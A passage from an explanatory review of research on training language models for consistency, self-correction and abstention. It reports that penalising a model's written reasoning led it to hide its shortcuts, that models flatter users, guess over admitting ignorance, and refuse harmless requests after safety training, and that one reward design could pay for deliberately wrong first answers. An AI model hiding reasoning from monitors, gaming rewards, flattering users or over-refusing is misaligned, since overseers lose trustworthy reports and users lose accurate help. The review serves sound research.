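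That evidence is fairly weak. Sycophancy fell in only 30% of the control runs, close to the 25% for consistency training, so the two differ more in their averages than in how often sycophancy fell. Compared directly with the control, only multi-view consistency raised sycophancy by a statistically significant amount. The control also used the model's most probable words, while most of the other methods sampled more randomly. If the η curves for sycophancy are flat too, the proposition can't explain why selection would raise it.

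The result may also not apply to the chatbots people use. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version, which had further training to follow instructions and suit human preferences. The faults were also artificial, and a habit learned from 20 arithmetic examples may behave differently from one that develops in ordinary training.

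Despite the paper's title, the experiment measured how common each fault became, not how hard it was to remove afterwards. A fault can become more common and still disappear as soon as someone presents evidence against it. To show lock-in, researchers would have to try to correct the models after the consistency training.

### The case for training on agreement

Consistency training can reduce sycophancy when the model's answers are good to begin with. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tests two methods that use two versions of each training question, one neutral and one in which the user says they prefer a wrong answer. The bias-augmented method, which James Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the model to answer both versions as it answered the neutral one. The activation method makes the model's internal activity on the two versions more similar.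 Both methods made models less likely to adopt the user's suggestion.

Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with their own results to the starting models. An ordinary model's neutral answers are usually not sycophantic, so training reinforces good behaviour. Their models already had the fault, and often showed it in their neutral answers too. In both cases the training spread the neutral answer to other versions of the question, so its value depended on how good that answer was.

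In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for consistency training. They argue that some failures are invisible in a single answer. A model's praise for a poem the user claims to have written may seem reasonable until someone compares it with the model's reply to a user who dislikes the same poem. They also argue that specifying how two answers should relate is often easier than specifying either answer. A developer may not know when a bridge opened, but can require the model to give the same date in English and French.

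Their framework uses a function, φ, which can be 0 when a set of answers is consistent and −1 when it is not. They recommend combining it with an ordinary training objective, for instance by maximising:

ordinary objective + λ × average φ

The number λ sets how much consistency counts. Training keeps the ordinary objective because a model could otherwise satisfy φ in useless ways, such as by giving answers too cautious to contradict each other. Pres and colleagues also accept that consistency training could make a model harmfully rigid on tasks that need flexibility, and describe this as an open question.

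In one of their examples, a model that learns "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan" should also learn to reject statements that contradict it. The example unintentionally illustrates the danger, because the statement is false. Meiji's son Taishō succeeded him in 1912, so a model trained this way would learn to reject a true statement about Taishō because it contradicts a false one about Meiji. The training would make the model more consistent, but it would also turn one error into several connected errors.

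A model may find it harder to give up a false belief that it has made consistent with many others. Similarly, in the earlier table of commitments, a date was easier to withdraw when no other statement depended on it. However, the connections between beliefs also give the model more chances to discover the error, since evidence against any connected belief would also count against the false one.

### An objective that either side can satisfy

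Requiring two statements to agree doesn't determine which of them should change. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a conflict between what a model says it will do and what it does. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, said it would not respond to requests that involve discrimination, but then wrote an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers.

The method samples a rule from the model in one prompt and a response to a request in another, then rewards the model when the rule fits the response. Training can update the rule, the response or both:

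L = λ × L(behaviour) + (1 − λ) × L(explanation)

With λ = 0, only the explanations change, so the model learns to describe what it already does. With λ = 1, only the behaviour changes, so the model learns to follow its stated rules.

Changing the explanations and changing the behaviour both made the model more consistent. After the explanations changed, another model that used them to write requests the trained model would refuse succeeded 92% of the time, up from 36%. After the behaviour changed, the success rate of harmful requests in a standard safety test fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, but the model also refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Changing both together gave results in between, with a 91% success rate for requests written to be refused and 3.5% for harmful requests in the safety test.

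The researchers could choose what to change because they knew what they wanted to preserve. They changed the explanation to make the model more honest about its existing behaviour, and changed the behaviour to make the model safer. A reward for agreement doesn't specify which answer to keep. If a model has dated a bridge to both 1932 and 1934, it could earn the reward by always saying 1932, always saying 1934, or avoiding dates altogether.

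In these experiments too, models without safeguards often gave vague answers, settling on the principle "be safe" for every kind of request, which fits almost any response but predicts very little. The researchers needed more specific questions and additional rewards to prevent this. Training on agreement could similarly teach a model to avoid contradictions by being vague, and a test that counted only contradictions would make this hard to distinguish from an honest admission of ignorance.

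### Whether more consistent models make more mistakes

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) compared existing models instead of training new ones. They asked ten models to produce something with a particular property, then asked each model whether its own output had that property. In one test, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was correct, then answer the rewritten question. The tests covered 491 concepts.

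The researchers then measured how often each model repeated a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Across 440 combinations of model and medical concept, more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for their accuracy on medical exam questions.

Consistency was measured on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The estimated coefficient was 1.116, meaning that an increase of 0.1 in consistency went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The association was statistically significant (p = 0.036) when the analysis accounted for correlation between results from the same model.

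Individual models were not clearly more likely to repeat mistakes on the concepts they applied most consistently (coefficient 0.147, p = 0.66). The main result therefore rests on differences among ten models, which also differ in size, training and developer. Any of these could affect both consistency and medical mistakes.

The measure may also give high scores to models that tend to approve outputs. A model that always answers "yes" when asked whether an output is acceptable will often agree with itself, but it will also miss errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge they couldn't fully separate this tendency from consistency. Much of the association depended on one test, in which a model had to give a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judge it. Many of the medical mistakes were also incomplete answers, such as advice that left out a warning, so the test and the mistakes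 may partly reflect the same weakness.

The study gives good reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone, but it is not evidence that consistency training causes mistakes, because the researchers didn't train the models themselves and didn't know how much consistency training each had received.

### The missing test across turns

The modern methods enforce agreement between separate samples, different prompts, or a rule and a response. In most cases, the model never has both answers in its context. In self-refinement, the draft is in context when the model writes the revision, but the task isn't to resolve a contradiction. A model could learn to give the same answer in separate chats and still correct itself readily when a conflict appears within one conversation.

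Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a model for consistency and a second copy on the same number of its own answers, not selected for consistency. They would then show each copy two of its conflicting answers, with and without evidence, and record how often it reached the right one. If the consistency-trained copy corrected fewer errors, even on questions where both copies had started with the same wrong answer, that would be evidence that the training locks in errors. No such experiment appears to have been published.

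The nearest evidence comes from training models to resist pressure. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a model abandoning a right answer because a user objects without evidence and correcting a wrong one because it receives a note with relevant facts. They trained four small models on pairs of better and worse replies. Some pairs taught a model to keep right answers under pressure, and others taught it to correct wrong answers when given evidence. Some training runs used both kinds.

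The next table shows the changes, in percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of questions. Ideally, the model gives up fewer answers under pressure and corrects more errors when given evidence.

| Training | Fact-checking: right answers lost to pressure | Fact-checking: errors corrected by evidence | Little-known subjects: right answers lost to pressure | Little-known subjects: errors corrected by evidence |
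|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −41.9 | +9.6 |
| Respond to evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | −26.4 | +11.5 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | −46.9 | +13.5 |

Learning to resist pressure made the model much worse at accepting evidence on the fact-checking questions, but on questions about little-known subjects it improved at both. Across the 16 combinations of four models and four sets of questions, training to resist pressure worked in 12, and in nine of those the model became worse at correcting errors in at least one of two tests. Training on examples of both resisting pressure and accepting evidence prevented most of the damage in some models but not in others.

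One possible reason is that yielding under pressure and accepting evidence rely on many of the same neurons. On one set of questions, Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons that contributed most to each response. Between 32 and 45 of them were the same, depending on the model. Training that weakens one response may therefore weaken the other, making the model less likely to change its answer for any reason.

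The researchers knew the right answers and trained the models to keep only those, so this was not consistency training. Training a model to agree with its earlier turns, without checking whether they were right, would also reward it for keeping wrong answers. This could harm the model's ability to correct errors more than the training in this experiment did, but nobody has measured whether it does.

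## Training models to retract, re-check or abstain

A reward for agreement doesn't depend on which answer the model settles on. Other training methods reward a model for ending with the right answer, or for saying that it can't answer yet. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Nearly all the experiments use an instruction or a user's message to prompt the model to reconsider, so they test how it resolves a problem rather than whether it notices one unaided.

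### Why copying corrections fails

An obvious way to teach self-correction is to train a model on examples of it. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved a maths problem, received a message that its solution might contain an error, and tried again. The message was the same whether the solution was right or wrong.

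The researchers recorded many such pairs of attempts and fine-tuned the model on them in different ways. The table's last row gives the results of SCoRe, the reinforcement learning method they developed afterwards. The last two columns show percentages of all problems.

| Training examples | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
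| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections, plus pairs of right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers matched with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Wrong answers matched with right ones, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

A training set of successful corrections contains only wrong first answers, so it doesn't teach the model to leave a right answer alone. Adding pairs in which both answers are right fixed this, but one of the resulting models then made no corrections.

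Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. The first is distribution shift. The recorded mistakes come from the model before training, and the trained model makes different ones. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the recorded mistakes but worse at correcting its own new ones. The second is behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then barely changes it.

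Reinforcement learning addresses distribution shift because the model trains on the mistakes it currently makes. It doesn't prevent collapse, since a model that gets every training problem right the first time receives as much reward as one that corrects its errors.

### Rewarding a better second answer

SCoRe addresses collapse in two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can therefore earn more only by improving its second attempt. In the second stage, both answers count, and there is a bonus for improvement. Leaving out a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the reward is:

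r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. If α is 2, the reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for being right twice, 0 for being wrong twice and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

By this calculation, a model would get the highest reward by deliberately getting the first answer wrong. Accuracy on the first attempt rose to 60.0%, so that doesn't seem to have happened. Both stages contributed to the 4.4-point gain between attempts, which fell to 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus.

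The untrained model had lost 11.2 points on its second attempt, so the improvement was 15.6 points. Of these, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. On maths, SCoRe mainly taught the model when to leave an answer alone. On programming tasks, tested with Gemini 1.0 Pro, it did more to teach correction. The share of problems changed from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, while the share changed from right to wrong fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

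### Freeing a model from its earlier replies

SCoRe's model gets no new facts between attempts, but in a conversation the user often supplies some. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, studied conversations in which the user either reveals a problem piece by piece or states the whole problem with some false values and then corrects them one at a time. The researchers use "contextual inertia" to mean a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning even after the user has corrected it.

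GPT-4o attributed 70% to 90% of the errors in the failed conversations to earlier replies. This may overstate how much removing those replies would help. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replacing earlier replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss from revealing instructions in pieces. The two figures cover different models and conversations, and GPT-4o judged only problems that the model usually solved when given all the information at once.

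The training method uses the model's own behaviour on the complete problem as an "anchor". It selects conversations in which the model does worse than it would if it had received everything in one message. The reward for a final reply is then:

R = Rᵥ + αRₛ

Rᵥ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Rₛ is higher when the original model would probably have written the same reply if given the complete problem in one message. The next table shows accuracy on maths problems when the user corrected false values.

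| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on right answers | Rewarded for right answers | Rewarded for right answers and closeness to the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 60.3% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9% | 69.4% | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 81.4% | 80.9% | 88.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.5% | 51.9% | 62.0% | 64.0% |

Training the models to copy right answers made three of the four worse, which fits Kumar and colleagues' results. Reinforcement learning improved all four, but the anchor added little to the gain from simply rewarding right answers. The anchor helped more when the user only added information, raising accuracy on maths by a further 4.1 to 7.9 percentage points.

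The anchor is a form of consistency training, since it rewards a model for agreeing with what it would have said in another setting. The researchers found that it worked about as well without the reward for right answers, which would be useful when the right answers aren't known. But their method for selecting conversations relies on checking answers. Without that check, the anchor could also reinforce a model's own mistakes.

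Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, also improve a model's answers in conversation by using its answers to problems stated in full. They first fine-tune the model on examples in which it waits, or asks for what is missing, until it has all the facts. Then they run two copies of the model. The "student" sees the conversation, including its own earlier replies, and the "teacher" sees the same facts in a single list. Training brings the student's probabilities for each word of the final answer closer to the teacher's.

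Before training, the five models lost about 31% or more of their accuracy when maths problems were revealed in pieces. After training, their accuracy on problems in pieces was 92% to 100% of their original accuracy on the complete problems. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 44.7% to 55.6% after the first stage of training and 71.7% after the second. It reached only 60.0% when the earlier replies in the second stage came from a fixed collection instead of Llama itself, which is more evidence that models need to be trained on their own output. However, the smallest model's accuracy on complete problems in list form fell from 60.2% to 52.6%.

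This training works partly by preventing contradictions, because a model that waits for all the facts has no early answer to contradict. The simulated users in the main test never corrected anything they had said. In a preliminary test with one model, users gave false values and later corrected them, and accuracy was similar.

### Rewarding a model for waiting

Training can also reward a model directly for waiting. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) withheld part of the problem in some training conversations and rewarded the model for saying it couldn't solve the problem. In the others, they rewarded a correct final answer. Their curriculum begins with complete problems and moves to longer conversations once the model's average reward reaches 80% of its starting level.

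Before training, Qwen3 8B kept an average of 62.6% of its accuracy across four kinds of task when instructions came in pieces. Training raised this to 75.1%. The model also abstained on 73.4% of unsolvable problems after training, up from 33.5%.

The balance between the two rewards mattered a great deal, as tests with the smaller Qwen3 1.7B showed.

| Training conversations with information withheld | Accuracy kept when instructions came in pieces | Abstained on unsolvable problems |
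|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

The model abstained less than before when it was rewarded only for right answers. When half the conversations were unsolvable, it abstained on nearly all the unsolvable problems but also did badly on those it could have solved. Abstaining is easier to learn than solving problems, so a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model can tell when it lacks an answer.

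The models in this experiment learned to recognise missing information. A model that has given two dates for a bridge has a different problem, because the user's question is complete but the model doesn't know the answer. Disagreement between its answers could serve as a signal to abstain, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that methods that look for disagreement can miss consistent, systematic errors.

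### How grading discourages "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this teaches models to guess. A blind guess at a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, the model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

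Suppose two models can answer 600 of 1,000 questions without guessing. On the other 400, the first abstains, while the second guesses and is right a quarter of the time.

| Grading | Model that admits ignorance | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a right answer, 0 otherwise | 600 | 700 |
| 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, 0 for "I don't know" | 600 | 400 |

The guessing model scores higher under the usual grading even though it gives 300 wrong answers, but a penalty for wrong answers reverses the result. With a penalty of t / (1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer has a probability above t of being right. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points.

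The usual grading also favours a model that picks one of its two conflicting answers over one that expresses uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues therefore think adding a few tests for made-up facts won't be enough, and the main tests must stop penalising uncertainty. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

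Their argument assumes that developers train models to do well on such tests. The drop in abstention from 23.0% to 17.4% in Li, Chen and colleagues' experiment is direct evidence that rewarding only right answers can have this effect, though it comes from one small model.

Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI. In an article about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. It also accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. This view gives OpenAI a reason to reward abstention, but it isn't evidence of how often the company's models abstain.

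### Learning when to change, keep or ignore

A model that readily changes its answer may also change it for bad reasons. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can change its conclusions when the evidence changes, keep them when it doesn't, and ignore irrelevant remarks. The paper calls this contextual belief management.

In one task, a model works out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. After each clue, it must list every rule that is still possible. Suppose the candidates are "ascending order" and "sum greater than 10", and the first clue is that 3, 8, 1 fits the rule. The numbers aren't in ascending order, so only the sum rule remains. If a later message corrects the clue to say that 3, 8, 1 does not fit, the model must drop the sum rule and restore "ascending order". The other task works the same way with possible faults in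 an electrical circuit.

The researchers trained models with a reward based on how closely their list matched the correct one. The next table gives failure rates for Qwen3.5 9B, which they trained only on the number task.

| Failure | Number task: before | Number task: with instructions | Number task: after training | Circuit task: before | Circuit task: after training on the number task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
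| Changed its list without new evidence | 47.0% | 49.0% | 6.0% | 43.2% | 20.0% |
| Failed to revise its list after a correction | 60.0% | 69.0% | 8.0% | 62.7% | 21.4% |
| Let irrelevant remarks change its list | 83.7% | 81.4% | 18.6% | 95.4% | 34.9% |

Detailed instructions on how to track the evidence hardly helped this model and sometimes worsened its performance. Training reduced all three failures, and the improvement carried over to the circuit task. Across both models and both tasks, training lowered failure rates by an average of 70.9%.

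The absolute rates look high partly because the scoring is strict. Each test runs several times, and failing any run counts as failing the whole test. A model with a 20% chance of failing each run would fail at least one of five independent runs 67% of the time.

Xu and colleagues' training included no irrelevant remarks, yet their models became better at ignoring them. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, training a model to resist pressure often made it worse at accepting evidence. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues trained their models both to keep and to revise their conclusions, always according to the evidence. But mixed training didn't help every model in Ma and colleagues' experiment, so the type of task may matter too.

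In the number and circuit tasks, the evidence is clearly marked, but a real user might write, "I'm an engineer and that date is wrong", which could be useful evidence or an empty appeal to authority. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters out too much could stop responding to legitimate feedback.

### Finding the mistaken step

When a conversation goes wrong, a model may not know which of its earlier conclusions to withdraw. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, address this with Loci, a separate program that runs alongside a model without retraining it. Loci treats the conversation as a series of updates, each of which rules out some of the things the user might want. If the user rejects the model's proposal, Loci estimates the probability that each update ruled out the right option:

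cᵢ = the sum of b(x) over every option x that update i ruled out

Here b(x) is the estimated probability, after the rejection, that the user wants x. Suppose a user rejects a proposed flight, leaving flights A, B and C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the model had ruled out A and B because it thought the user wanted to leave before 6 p.m., the probability that this update is wrong is 0.9. If it had ruled out only C because it thought the user wanted a direct flight, the probability that the update is wrong is 0.1.

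Loci removes an update that is very likely to be wrong, asks the user to confirm one that is doubtful, and keeps the rest.

In test games where a model asks questions to identify something the user has in mind, a model using Loci needed an average of 8.1 more exchanges after a wrong guess, compared with 41.8 when it started again knowing only that the guess was wrong. In each of four subject areas, models using Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer exchanges than those using the best alternative.

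Recovery took 41.1% fewer exchanges when Loci chose which updates to check with the user than when Llama 3.1 8B was asked to find its own mistakes. The misunderstanding that caused a mistake may also stop a model from recognising it, which would also help explain why models caught so few of their natural errors in Tsui's experiment.

Restarting did much better on tasks such as finding a hotel than on other tasks, because users could quickly restate what they wanted, though it still took 3.2 exchanges compared with 2.6 for Loci. Loci also needs a complete list of possible answers, a user whose goal stays the same, and a rejection from the user to show that something is wrong. It therefore helps a model resolve a failure but not notice a contradiction before the user does.

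### When a penalty hides the problem

Developers could also try to reduce contradictions by penalising a model whenever it visibly changes its answer, but a result from Google suggests that the model might learn to hide the changes. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

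This is only an analogy, since the penalty was for shortcuts, not contradictions. But an inconsistency is easier to detect when a model writes "I said 1932 earlier, but the record gives 1933" than when it writes only "1933". A penalty for visible inconsistency could therefore favour correcting the date without mentioning the change, even though a user who has already relied on 1932 needs to be told.

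Rewarding only the final answer avoids that penalty but gives a model no credit for acknowledging a mistake. SCoRe's bonus is the same whether the model says its first answer was wrong or replaces it without comment. Yang and Jia's fine-tuning taught a model to say when a name it had just given was wrong, but it also made the model retract more correct answers.
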